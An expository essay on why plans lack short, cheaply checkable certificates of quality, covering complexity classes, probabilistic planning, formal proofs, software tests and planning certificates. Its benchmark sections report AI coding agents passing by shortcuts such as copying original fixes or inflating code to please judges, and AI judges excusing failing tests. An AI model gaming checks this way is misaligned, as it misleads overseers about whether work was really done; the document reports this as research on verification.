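# Why plans lack short certificates of quality that a weak verifier can check

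## What is a short certificate, and what would it certify about a plan?

In complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require, a certificate, or witness, is a string of symbols that lets a checker confirm a claim. A certificate can be very hard to find but easy to check. For example, a reader can follow every line of a mathematical proof that he could never have invented. Someone who proposes a plan, such as a course of treatment or a flood defence, usually claims that it will turn out well on average across many possible futures, only one of which will happen. It is not obvious what short text could confirm such a claim to a person who did not do the planning.

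### The factors of a large number

In the RSA Factoring Challenges, which date from 1991, the task is to recover the two large primes that were multiplied to produce each published number. Factoring the 250-digit RSA-250 took 2,700 years of computing time on powerful processor cores, spread over tens of thousands of machines, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). Cook reports in *New RSA number factored* that the record has since moved to RSA-260, which has 260 digits (862 bits). Eric Lu factored it on 3 September 2026, and PrimePages, an online collection of primes, gives the larger factor in full in its entry *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026).

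Anyone can divide RSA-260 by Lu's 130-digit number and see that the remainder is zero, as Scientific American points out, so nobody has to trust him. The claim is that RSA-260 has a factor other than 1 and itself. The factor is the certificate, and the verifier is the procedure that does the division. Lu is the prover, the powerful and untrusted party that tries to convince the verifier. A verifier is weak if it has far less computing power, time or expertise than the prover.

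A certificate is short if its length grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem, such as the square or the cube of the number of digits. A table of every possible divisor of a 260-digit number would also settle the matter, but the length of such a table grows exponentially with the number of digits, and no one could store or read it.

### Four classes of problem

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class in which every yes-answer has a short certificate. *P ?= NP* (Aaronson, 2017) states the condition for NP using a verifier M, a program that runs in polynomial time. If the answer to a question x is yes, M accepts the pair (x, w) for some string w of polynomial length, a property called completeness. If the answer is no, M rejects the pair for every w, which is called soundness. In protocols that use randomness,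 both properties hold only with high probability.

The class coNP is the counterpart of NP and contains the problems for which every no-answer has a short certificate. Factoring belongs to both classes. For example, the answer to whether RSA-260 has a prime factor of 129 digits or fewer is no. The list of its two prime factors proves this, since both have 130 digits and a computer can confirm in polynomial time that both are prime. Most hard problems are not known to belong to both classes. A single route of 900 kilometres or less through fifty cities refutes the claim that every route is longer, but nobody knows a short text that would confirm such a claim in general.

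PP is the class of problems that can be solved by deciding whether more than half of a computation's random paths accept. In the standard example, the input is a logical formula, and the problem is to decide whether most true-or-false assignments to its variables satisfy it. A single satisfying assignment proves that the formula can be satisfied, but it gives the verifier almost no information about the majority, which may depend on one of the 2^n possible assignments for n variables.

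PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Board games supply the best-known cases. Aaronson notes that there is no obvious NP witness for the claim that White has a win in chess, because the witness would have to give White's reply to every possible line of play by Black. (The mathematical version of the game uses boards of any size and caps the number of moves.)

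Both NP and coNP lie inside PP, and PP lies inside PSPACE. No one has proved that any of these classes is larger than another, or even larger than P, so nearly every statement that some problem lacks short certificates rests on a conjecture. The usual conjecture is that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse. An NP problem asks whether some string has an easily checked property, and a coNP problem asks whether all strings have it. The next level of the hierarchy asks whether every string w has a string z that answers it, or whether some w works against every z, and each further level adds one more alternation. The hierarchy collapses if two neighbouring levels are equal, because every level above would then equal them too. If NP equalled coNP, for example, the whole hierarchy would shrink to NP.

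Most complexity theorists think that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse at any level. One intuition, from Aaronson, is that it would be strange for the hierarchy to collapse at its 37th level but not all the way down. A theorem of the form "if X, then the hierarchy collapses" therefore counts as strong evidence against X, but does not refute it. The conjecture that the hierarchy does not collapse is stronger than P ≠ NP, so a person could accept P ≠ NP and still doubt the conjecture.

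### Plans, policies and models

Suppose that a patient has pneumonia, which is bacterial with probability 0.6 and fungal with probability 0.4, and that no examination shows directly which it is. An antibiotic cures 80% of bacterial cases and no fungal ones. An antifungal drug cures 80% of fungal cases and no bacterial ones, and it causes liver failure in one in a hundred of the patients who take it. A blood test names the right illness nine times in ten, and there is time for one course of one drug. (All these figures are invented.)

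A plan specifies what to do. For example, "Give the antibiotic" is a plan that cures the patient with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. A policy is a plan whose next action may depend on what the planner has observed so far. "Run the blood test and give the drug that matches the result" is a policy. It succeeds whenever the test is right and the drug then works, so it cures the patient with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. These probabilities are the two plans' values. In general, a plan's value is either its probability of reaching a goal or its expected total reward. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, by Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, uses the probability of reaching a goal and treats the two measures as essentially interchangeable, apart from a technicality about how steeply a model discounts later rewards.

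If the doctor could see the illness, the situation would be a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities with which each action turns one state into another, and the agent always knows the current state. The best policy would then cure 80% of patients. Because the doctor sees only a test result that depends on the hidden illness, the situation is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), and the best cure rate is eight percentage points lower. Observation helps even when nothing is hidden. In a toy world by Littman and colleagues, a child digs a moat and then builds a sand castle behind it. Digging twice regardless of the result and then building succeeds with probability 0.4375. Digging until the moat holds, up to three times, succeeds with probability 0.46875 and takes less digging on average.

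The horizon is the number of steps over which a plan runs and is judged. In the pneumonia example, it covers one course of treatment. A chronic illness might call for a decision every week for a year. If each week brings one of two test results, there are 2^52 possible sequences of results, about 4.5 quadrillion. A rollout is one run of a policy from start to finish, simulated or real. Its probability is easy to compute by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. The value of the policy is the sum of these products over every run that reaches the goal.

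How large a problem looks depends on how it is written down. An explicit model lists every state, while a compact model describes states by variables, so that n yes-or-no variables stand for 2^n states. A medical record with 40 yes-or-no entries already has about 1.1 trillion states, and an explicit model would need, for each action, a table covering every pair of states. The compact model needs only a rule for each entry, such as how a given drug changes the chance of fever in a patient with a given infection. Littman and colleagues observe that a computer can use such rules to quickly draw a next state at random with the right probabilities, or to work out the probability of any one transition. The sum over all runs is hard to compute, and they prove that for short plans in compact models, comparing it with a threshold is among the hardest problems in PP. A short certificate for a compact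 model must therefore be short relative to the 40 entries. A certificate that goes through a trillion states is too long, although it would count as short if the model had listed them all.

### Three meanings of "this plan is good"

A certificate might certify that a plan's value reaches a stated threshold, for example that the test-and-match policy cures at least 70% of patients. Two successful runs are enough to confirm this. In one, the illness is bacterial, the test is right and the antibiotic works, which has probability 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.432. In the other, the illness is fungal, the test is right and the antifungal works, which has probability 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.288. Together they give 0.72. These two calculations are a valid certificate because the verifier can ignore every other run, which could only raise the total. Over a year of weekly decisions, however, there may be quadrillions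 of successful runs, none much more likely than the rest, so any list short enough to read would cover almost none of the probability. A short certificate would have to establish the sum without listing its terms.

Calling a plan good may also mean that no other plan does better. With two test results and two drugs, there are only four policies, with values of 0.72, 0.48, 0.32 and 0.08, so a verifier can check them all. With ten weekly rounds of test and treatment, where each choice may depend on all the results so far, the number of policies has more than 600 digits. Aaronson makes the same distinction for optimisation in general. Whether some solution has a cost of at most K is an NP question, because the solution itself is the witness. Whether a given solution has the lowest cost is presumably not an NP question, because no single solution can prove that. Proving that a plan is the best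 requires an upper bound on the value of every possible plan. Sometimes a rough bound is easy to find. Neither drug cures more than 80% of any group of patients, so no policy can have a value above 0.8. Test-and-match, at 0.72, is therefore within 0.08 of the best possible value, but this bound doesn't show whether it is the best policy.

The sentence may instead mean that the chance of disaster stays below a stated bound. Test-and-match gives the antifungal to 42% of patients, so about 4.2 in a thousand suffer liver failure. If the hospital insists on fewer than one in a thousand, test-and-match fails despite having the highest value, and the plain antibiotic passes with a value of only 0.48. A list of runs is a poor certificate for this kind of claim, even in models of moderate size. The verifier has to assume the worst about every run the prover leaves out, so the list of safe runs must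 cover more than 99.9% of the probability, whereas 70% was enough to establish the cure rate. A better certificate shows why the disaster cannot happen or why it must be rare. For the antibiotic, one line is enough, stating that the plan never uses the drug that damages the liver.

All three claims are about a model, which may not match the real hospital. If the hospital's blood test is right only seven times in ten, test-and-match cures 56% of patients, and the two-line certificate for 0.72 is still correct for the model but not for the hospital. Checking Lu's factors by division avoids this problem because the claim is about the number itself. The disaster claim is the most fragile of the three. If the antibiotic causes liver failure in one patient in 500, the safety certificate is useless even though the cure rates don't change.

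### Two kinds of weakness

A verifier may be weak because it has little computing time. Complexity theory models this weakness directly, by treating the verifier as a program with a polynomial limit on its steps, while the prover may have no limit. But a verifier may also be weak because it understands little of the subject. A hospital manager can multiply 0.6 by 0.9 by 0.8 but doesn't know whether 0.9 is a believable accuracy for a blood test. A lung specialist with two minutes to spare can judge the 0.9 but doesn't have time to work through the runs. Extra computing time would help the specialist but not the manager.

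Complexity theory applies only by analogy to a verifier who lacks understanding. Aaronson writes that the question of whether P = NP would automate creativity concerns "only creativity whose fruits can quickly be verified by computer programs". A program that writes great plays needs a test for great plays, and he says that how well a machine could learn such a test from the preferences of human experts is an empirical question outside mathematics. The same is true of a test for plans whose merit depends on whether a patient will find the side effects bearable. Theorists can model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that the verifier may question but not inspect. Results about such a verifier show what follows if the oracle's answers are right, but not whether they are right. So a theorem that a weak verifier can check some claim is less useful to the manager than it seems, unless every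 step that calls for medical knowledge has been replaced by one that does not.

### What the claim asserts

"Plans lack short certificates" means that no general scheme exists for certifying how good a plan is. Such a scheme would need one fast verifier and one polynomial bound on certificate length that work for every model, plan and threshold. If the plan meets the threshold, some string within the bound must make the verifier accept, and if it does not, no string can. For compact models, this claim rests on the conjectures about complexity classes described above. It also assumes that the plan itself is short. Littman and colleagues point out that in some domains the only plans that work may take exponential space to write down, which would make them too long for a fast verifier to read.

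A particular plan may still be checkable. The pneumonia policy, for example, has a two-line certificate. Formally, a single plan cannot be defined as lacking a certificate, because any one true claim has a trivial verifier with the right answer built in. Hardness is defined only over an unlimited family of ever larger problems, and it describes the worst case. Many people object that practical problems have enough structure to avoid the worst case. Aaronson grants that this is sometimes true and sometimes false, and cryptography is a field devoted to making it false. Whether the plans people actually want to check are more like the pneumonia policy or RSA-260 depends on those plans and can't be settled by a theorem about the general scheme.

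The claim also covers only strings that the verifier reads without interacting with a prover. A verifier that can ask a prover unpredictable questions, or hear two provers argue against each other, may be able to confirm things that have no short certificate.

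## What do proofs and code tests give a checker that a plan does not?

A formal proof is the clearest example of a text that a checker can accept without trusting whoever wrote it. It consists of lines, and every line must either be an assumption or follow from earlier lines by a rule from a fixed list. Here is a proof that the sum of two even numbers, a and b, is even:

1. a = 2m, by assumption.
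2. b = 2n, by assumption.
3. a + b = 2m + 2n, from lines 1 and 2 by addition.
4. a + b = 2(m + n), from line 3 by the distributive law.
5. a + b is even, from line 4 by the definition of "even".

A checker can verify line 4 using only line 3 and the distributive law, without knowing why the author took this step or what comes later. If line 4 read "a + b = 2mn", the checker could reject the proof at that line, even though the proof's conclusion is true. The rules never lead from true lines to a false one, so a proof of a false statement from true assumptions must break a rule at some line. The time needed to find that line grows with the length of the proof, however hard the proof was to discover.

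### Small programs that check large proofs

Computers check longer proofs in the same way. *Generative Logic* (2025) describes a reasoning program that outputs its proofs as a graph, which records the inference rule and source formulas for every derived formula. A separate verifier, which shares no code with the prover, then checks the graph. The checker can be much less capable than the prover. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), a dissertation on compilers that secretly corrupt the programs they translate, used a program called prover9 to find proofs and one called Ivy to check them. Ivy is a simple program that cannot create proofs and only confirms that each step is correct.

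Logicians say that a large proof system meets the de Bruijn criterion if a small checker guarantees the correctness of everything the system proves. According to *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019), the checker, or kernel, of the prover HOL Light has only several hundred lines of code, but most of the other provers in the survey have no such kernel. Even a small kernel may contain a mistake. *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?* (2025) argues that people should prove the kernel itself correct, as the Candle project has done for HOL Light.

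Proofs that are easy to check can still be very long. *Formalizing Size-Optimal Sorting Networks* (2015) concerns a computer proof about the smallest circuits of comparisons that can sort any list of a given length. The search program produced a 27-gigabyte log of about 70 million cases in which one partial circuit made another redundant. An independent checker went through the log in just over six hours without repeating the search. Checking took much less computation than searching, but such a log presumably grows too fast with the length of the list to count as a short certificate.

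A checker must also know what the proved statement means. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of formally verified software, separates the formal question of whether a proof follows the rules from the informal question of whether the statement means what people take it to mean. The project in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) relies entirely on this division. An AI system writes the proofs, the kernel of a prover called Lean checks them, and no human reviews them. A human only has to decide whether the statement is the intended one. The project also covers hardware, where Lean checks the link from the specification to the generated design files, and other programs check that the final list of logic gates matches those files. A manufacturing fault in the chip would escape all of these checks. The fault would not make the proof invalid, because validity depends only on the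 text, but the proof covers only what its statement describes.

### What a passing test establishes

Most software comes with tests and no proof. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 possible pairs, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. Any feasible set of tests would cover almost none of them. He concluded that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...". *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that programs with few enough inputs are an exception, since running every input proves such a program correct.

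"This program gives the right output on every input" is a universal claim, like the claim that every route through fifty cities is longer than 900 kilometres. One failing input is a short certificate that the claim is false, provided that the program runs quickly and the right output is easy to recognise. A passing test establishes the claim only for that input. Dijkstra's remedy was to stop treating the program as a black box and to prove the claim by reasoning from the program's structure.

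Someone also has to decide what result a test should expect. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) warns that AI systems that write and test code can become overconfident, because code can pass the tests without meeting the full specification. The tests are even weaker evidence if the same AI system wrote them. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) observes that such tests are no longer independent of the code, so the user must check both the tests and the program against what he wanted.

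### Two audits of programming benchmarks

OpenAI has measured how often tests are wrong in two widely used benchmarks for AI programmers. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real open-source projects. The AI system receives a description of a bug and the unrepaired code, and it succeeds if its fix passes tests it hasn't seen. Some of these tests fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed, and others check that everything else still works. Three software engineers independently reviewed each problem before the benchmark was released.

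OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, each examined by at least six engineers. The engineers found that 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws in their tests or description. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct repair did not need. In one case the tests imported a function named get_annotation, which the description never mentioned, so any solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description did not request. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws. OpenAI chose the 138 problems because o3, one of its earlier models, did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts, so the rate for all 500 is probably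 lower. But the roughly 82 flawed problems found in the audit make up 16% of the benchmark.

Passing results were also unreliable. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter missing from the description, and the model's written reasoning shows that it took the parameter from memorized release notes for the project. Such a pass may reflect the model's training data more than its programming ability.

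OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks, and then audited it too. According to *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) to be broken, and a panel of five engineers per task judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, judged 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That range excludes tasks whose tests are too easy to pass, which may explain part of the gap. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the research firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after some models copied solutions from the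 projects' histories.

These flaws weaken both completeness and soundness, the two properties a verifier should have. A test that requires a particular function name rejects correct work, so the verifier is not complete. The verifier is also not sound if a test covers too little of the requested feature, because unfinished work can then pass. The engineers named weak coverage as the main flaw in 9.4% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, and the AI agents did so in 4.1%. Both figures may be too low, because neither group looked closely at the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

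### Four ways to judge a coding agent

Developers who train coding agents, AI systems that write and change software with little supervision, must score large amounts of the agents' work. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team tried four kinds of scoring signal on its own models. The team wants a signal that takes few resources to produce, reflects what the user intended and is hard to exploit. It argues that existing methods usually meet two of these three requirements.

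For repairs to existing software, the signal was a test suite. The team found that agents often passed by taking shortcuts, such as looking up the original repair online, so it added a monitor that examines the agent's commands, file edits and network access and lowers the reward when it detects a shortcut. On average across three versions of SWE-bench, passes that involved a detected shortcut fell from 28.57% of attempts to 0.56%, and other passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so a checker who saw only the test results would have preferred the model that cheated more. However, the same monitor was used both in training and to classify these passes, so any pass that used a shortcut it missed is counted as honest work.

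Web pages have to look right and respond properly, which ordinary tests do not capture. One team gave a language model the code, screenshots and a checklist averaging 25.9 items per task, and compared its scores with human judgements on 671 tasks. The model ranked eight AI systems in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation between 0.81 and 0.905. It agreed with people on only 34 to 41% of head-to-head comparisons, although ties may account for some of the disagreement. A judge can therefore be useful for ranking systems over hundreds of tasks but unreliable on any single page. Agents also learned to raise their scores by writing longer code. The team then built a judge that clicks through the page in a live browser and scores recordings of the session. Agents trained against this judge did not inflate their code, and when the team used it to select training examples,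 another model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84.

The third signal came from users. The team collected 125,528 records of senior engineers at the company working with a coding assistant, and had a language model label the engineers' reactions in each round. After the opening requests, 76.6% of reactions were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive, since satisfied users usually move on to the next request. The team then trained a model to favour the stretches of work that users had approved and avoid those they had rejected. It scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 28.1% on a private benchmark, while a model trained on the same data without the labels scored 54.2% and 14.8%. Users know better than anyone what they wanted, but they can react only after the agent has done the work.

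For the longest tasks, in which an agent writes a whole project from a description, the judge was also an agent. It turned the description into a checklist, inspected and ran the code, and gave a score. The team compared these scores with results from the original projects' test suites on 104 tasks. Early versions of the judge often read the code without running it, and some repaired faults before grading or made excuses for failing tests. Better instructions raised the rate at which it picked the best of up to four candidates from 57.9% to 67.4%, but even more detailed instructions lowered it to 59.6%. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge, the rate was 70.4%. Training on 9,139 examples that a judge had approved gave a score of 23.52, compared with 21.61 for the same number chosen at random. Training on all 19,050 examples gave 24.75, so selecting examples with a judge helped less than using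 about twice as much data.

The team concludes that no fixed signal stays useful as agents improve, and that the verifier must improve with them. Its results on shortcuts support this for test suites. The broader claim rests on one developer's experiments with its own models, and the paper does not follow all four signals through successive generations of agents. The paper also opens with the disputed claim that checking has become harder than producing. The four experiments do show that the less precisely a task is specified, the more its verifier has to rely on judgement.

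### A five-year tuberculosis programme

Suppose that a city has 1,000 new cases of tuberculosis a year. The health department proposes to buy vans with X-ray equipment in the first year, screen the poorer districts in the second, and spend the remaining three years treating the people it finds. Each patient takes tablets for six months, and a phone app sends reminders. The department expects 760 new cases in the fifth year. It arrived at this figure by assuming that cases will fall to 600 with probability 0.5, fall to 800 with probability 0.3, and rise to 1,100 with probability 0.2 because a drug-resistant strain spreads. (All these figures are invented.)

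The number 760 is an average over three futures, only one of which will happen. The department may have been right about the average even if there are 1,100 cases in the fifth year, and it may have been wrong but lucky if there are 600. This makes the plan harder to check than Dijkstra's multiplier, which a single wrong product proves faulty. A bad outcome refutes a claim about an average only if the claim implied that the outcome was nearly impossible.

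Proofs can deal with averages. Anyone can confirm that 0.5 × 600 + 0.3 × 800 + 0.2 × 1,100 = 760, and mathematicians routinely prove how long a program that uses random numbers will take on average. In those proofs the probabilities are part of the program's definition, but no calculation can show that a plan's estimate of a 0.2 chance of a resistant strain is correct.

The value of a step in the programme also depends on what comes after it. Buying the vans is sensible if the city still pays for treatment in the third year. If a new council cuts that budget, the city will have found hundreds of patients it cannot treat, and it would have done better to spend the money on something else. So a checker cannot judge the purchase from the earlier steps alone, the way he can check line 4 of the proof about even numbers against the lines before it. Line 4 stays valid whatever the author writes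 next, though it may turn out to be useless.

Large software projects resemble plans in that a poor early choice of structure can spoil months of later work. The Qwen Team's list of open problems includes tracing the success or failure of a finished project back to the decisions that produced it. But developers can at least test the finished project as a whole and change an early decision, while the city cannot reverse five years of screening and treatment.

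Checking steps one at a time also gives less assurance when each step is only probably right. Dijkstra noted that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of roughly p^N. If the tuberculosis programme has 60 monthly steps and each goes as intended with probability 0.98, independently of the others, the probability that all of them do is only about 0.3. In a valid proof, every line follows with certainty, so a longer proof gives no less assurance. The formula underestimates the chance of success for a plan that can recover from mistakes, but the checker then has to assess the recovery as well.

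Much of the information that would settle the matter does not exist when the city has to decide. Nobody knows how many people will come to the vans or how many will finish their tablets, and more computing time would not reveal it. The city finds out by carrying out the programme, and even then the early figures can mislead. In the second year the number of recorded cases will probably rise, because the vans find people whom no doctor had diagnosed. The figures would therefore look worse if the screening worked. Nor can the city go back to the first year and try something else, whereas the Qwen Team restores a project to its state before the repair and runs the tests again for every attempt. (If every step of a plan has a known and certain effect, a checker can replay it on paper in much the same way.)

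The reminder app falls between the two cases. A test can confirm within seconds that the app sends a message at eight in the morning on the right day, but a test suite cannot check whether the message gets a patient to take his tablets. The same is true of any software meant to change what its users do. The app is still easier to evaluate and improve than the programme as a whole, because the department can observe thousands of patients within months and revise the app, whereas it will see only one five-year programme in this city.

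Finally, the department may not have written down everything it means by success. Suppose cases fall to 600 because the vans went mainly to easy-to-reach districts, while cases among homeless people double. The programme has met its target of 760, but many people would still call it a failure. This is the least sharp of the differences between plans and code, since the SWE-bench tests also rely on requirements that the problem descriptions leave out. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026), which analyses 2,464 written criteria for grading the work of AI agents in finance, finds that judges need knowledge of the field that the criteria do not contain. Even with a formal proof, someone has to decide whether the statement it proves is the intended one.

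The Qwen Team says that people often can't fully state what they want until a counterexample shows them what they left out. A programmer may find that counterexample within minutes and add a test for it, but the city may not find it until the fifth year. The city can reduce this risk by writing a fuller standard in advance, such as fewer than 800 cases and no group worse off than today. The claim that the plan will meet that standard would be precise, but it would still be about outcomes that nobody can observe when the council votes.

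## When can a plan's quality be checked cheaply?

A plan is easiest to check in a world without chance or hidden facts, where the checker knows what each action does. Planning researchers usually describe such worlds in STRIPS, a notation from 1971. A STRIPS task has a list of yes-or-no facts, a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has a cost, some preconditions, and the facts it makes true or false. For example, a robot can pick up a ball only if it is in the same room as the ball and its gripper is empty. Afterwards it holds the ball and the gripper is full.

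The checker simulates the plan one action at a time, confirming that each action's preconditions hold, updating the facts and adding up the costs. The plan is valid if no precondition fails and the goal holds at the end. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers routinely run programs such as VAL to do this. The list of actions is therefore a certificate that the plan reaches the goal at a stated cost. The checker's work grows with the length of the plan, regardless of how many other plans the planner considered.

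The list of actions is not always short. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A puzzle with 40 discs takes less than a page to describe, but its shortest solution has 2^40 − 1 moves, about 1.1 trillion. A short argument can replace this list because a simple recursive rule generates all the moves, but such a shortcut probably doesn't exist for every task. Helmert and Schindler (2026) point out in *A Comparison of Unsolvability Certificates in Planning and Model Checking* that deciding whether a plan exists within a given cost is PSPACE-complete, making it one of the hardest problems in PSPACE. If every solvable task had some kind of short certificate, NP would equal PSPACE and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

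### Showing that no cheaper plan exists

Replaying a plan does not show that it is optimal. Suppose a room has 40 lamps, all off, and each has its own switch. The goal is to light every lamp with as few presses as possible. Replaying a plan with 40 presses shows that 40 are enough. To show that 39 are too few, a checker could try every plan with 39 presses, but there are far too many to try.

A better method is to find an invariant, a statement that stays true whatever anyone does. Here the invariant is "the number of lit lamps is at most the number of presses so far". It is true at the start, when both numbers are zero, and it stays true because each press adds one to the number of presses and at most one to the number of lit lamps. Lighting all 40 lamps therefore takes at least 40 presses. The proof is only a few lines long, although the lamps have 1.1 trillion possible states.

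The lower-bound certificates of Dold and colleagues have the same structure. Each certificate states an invariant about pairs of a state and the cost so far, and gives formal proofs that the invariant holds at the start, that every action preserves it, and that it fails in any goal state reached for less than the claimed minimum cost. The proofs use inequalities over integer-weighted sums of 0-1 variables, which suit arguments about cost, and the existing proof checker VeriPB can read them. Checking takes time polynomial in the combined size of the task and the certificate. Such a certificate exists exactly when no plan costs less than the claimed minimum, but it may be very long.

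Dold and colleagues show how the standard search method A* can write a certificate as it runs. A* explores states in order of the cost so far plus an optimistic estimate of the remaining cost. The modified version also records a constraint for every state it explores. This multiplies its running time only by a constant, provided that producing the proofs behind the estimates does too. If A* explores a billion states, however, the certificate has at least a billion entries. The user no longer has to trust the search program, but checking the certificate may not take much less computing time than the search. Lower-bound certificates cannot be short for every task unless NP equals PSPACE.

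Engineers face a similar problem when proving that a circuit can never enter an unsafe state. In 2024 a competition for programs that do this began to require certificates. These contain an invariant but no proofs, so the checker has to find the proofs itself. Helmert and Schindler note that this makes checking coNP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in coNP. In practice, checking usually took a fraction of the original programs' running time, and it exposed 21 invalid certificates.

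### Neural networks as plan checkers

A plan that VAL can easily replay may still be hard for another kind of checker. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) examines whether transformers, the neural networks behind large language models, can check longer plans after learning to check short ones.

In one test world, actions add balls of a given colour to a bag or remove them. The standard version allows redundant actions, such as adding red to a bag that already contains red, which change nothing. A stricter version forbids them, so a checker can find out whether the bag contains red by counting. It starts with 1 if the bag contained red at the beginning and 0 otherwise, adds 1 each time the plan adds red, and subtracts 1 each time the plan removes it. Counting fails in the standard version. If the bag starts without red and the plan is "add red,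 add red, remove red", the count is 1 but the bag contains no red, so the checker has to find the last action that involved red instead.

Sarrof and colleagues prove that transformers can learn to check plans of any length if every listed effect of an action changes the state, as in the strict version of STRIPS, or if actions only ever make facts true. Counting is enough in both cases. They do not expect transformers to succeed on longer plans in some ordinary STRIPS worlds that they construct, or in some worlds where an action's effect depends on the current state. In the puzzle Lights Out, for instance, pressing a lamp switches it and its neighbours on or off, so the checker has to track whether the number of presses is odd or even.

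The team trained small networks on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of up to 200. Half the plans were valid, so guessing would score 50%. In the ball world, with 15 objects and 181 to 200 actions, accuracy was 99.3% for the strict version and 63.5% for the standard one. In Lights Out, the networks did no better than guessing, even at the lengths they had trained on. The team then rewrote the puzzle with a separate action for every combination of a lamp's state and its neighbours' states, 512 in all, and accuracy was nearly perfect. Describing the same world differently can therefore make a plan easier for a neural network to check. Many standard test worlds already have the form that makes checking easier, including 70% of those in one track of a 2023 planning competition.

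These failures do not weaken the plan as a certificate, because an ordinary validator makes no mistakes on any of these worlds. The theory also assumes an idealised training process and a network that answers without writing out intermediate steps. A network that wrote down the state after every action could in principle replay the plan as VAL does. A network with 99.3% accuracy is still not a sound verifier, since an adversary could search for invalid plans that it accepts.

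### A table of success probabilities

When actions have random effects, replaying a plan once shows only one of many possible runs. If the world has few enough states to list, a verifier can use a table of probabilities instead. The sand-castle world of Littman and colleagues is small enough to do this by hand. Digging produces a moat with probability 1/2, and does nothing if one already exists. An attempt to build the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't. If the attempt fails when there is a moat, the moat collapses with probability 1/2. Once the castle is built, it stays up, and the moat no longer matters.

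For the plan "dig, erect, erect", the table gives the probability of ending with a castle for each state and each remaining part of the plan.

| State | Nothing left | erect | erect, erect | dig, erect, erect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No moat, no castle | 0 | 1/4 | 7/16 | 9/16 |
| Moat, no castle | 0 | 1/2 | 11/16 | 11/16 |
| Castle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The checker can verify each entry using only the column to its left. With two attempts left and no moat, the first attempt succeeds with probability 1/4. If it fails, the child has one attempt left and no moat, so the entry should be 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/4 = 7/16. Behind a moat, the first attempt succeeds with probability 1/2. If it fails, the moat survives half the time, so the last attempt succeeds with probability 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 3/8, and the entry should be 1/2 + 1/2 × 3/8 = 11/16. Digging first leads to either state with equal probability,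 so the whole plan succeeds with probability 1/2 × 11/16 + 1/2 × 7/16 = 9/16.

In general, let V_k(s) be the entry for state s with k actions left, and let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action a turns state s into s′. If a is the next action in the plan, the entry must satisfy

V_k(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V_{k−1}(s′),

where the sum runs over all states s′. This is a form of the Bellman equation. If the plan also earns rewards along the way, the expected reward for the next action goes on the right-hand side. The table resembles a formal proof in that every entry follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Someone who inflates the value of the plan must break the equation at some entry, because the column with no actions left comes directly from the goal.

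A small change turns the table into a proof that no policy does better. The checker now tests every action a that the child could take, whether or not the plan uses it, and requires that

V_k(s) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V_{k−1}(s′).

If the entries with k − 1 actions left are at least as large as the value of any policy, this inequality makes the same true of the entries with k actions left. The column with no actions left is exact, so by induction every entry in the table is an upper bound. A plan whose value equals the bound at the starting state is therefore optimal.

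"Dig, erect, erect" fails this test. If the child starts by trying to erect the castle, the right-hand side is 1/4 + 3/4 × 7/16 = 37/64, which is more than 9/16, or 36/64. The child does better by trying to erect the castle three times and never digging. This plan is optimal because the columns with one and two attempts left pass the test and neither first action can give more than 37/64. With three states, two actions and three steps, a full test takes 18 comparisons, and the checker does not have to go through all 512 policies that choose an action from the current state and the number of steps left.

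For a plan with a fixed horizon, the checker could compute the table itself with about as much work as checking it. Littman and colleagues show that evaluating such plans in explicit models belongs to a class of problems inside P that computers can solve very quickly in parallel. A table from an untrusted prover is more useful when the plan has no fixed horizon, since checking a solution to a large set of equations takes less work than finding one.

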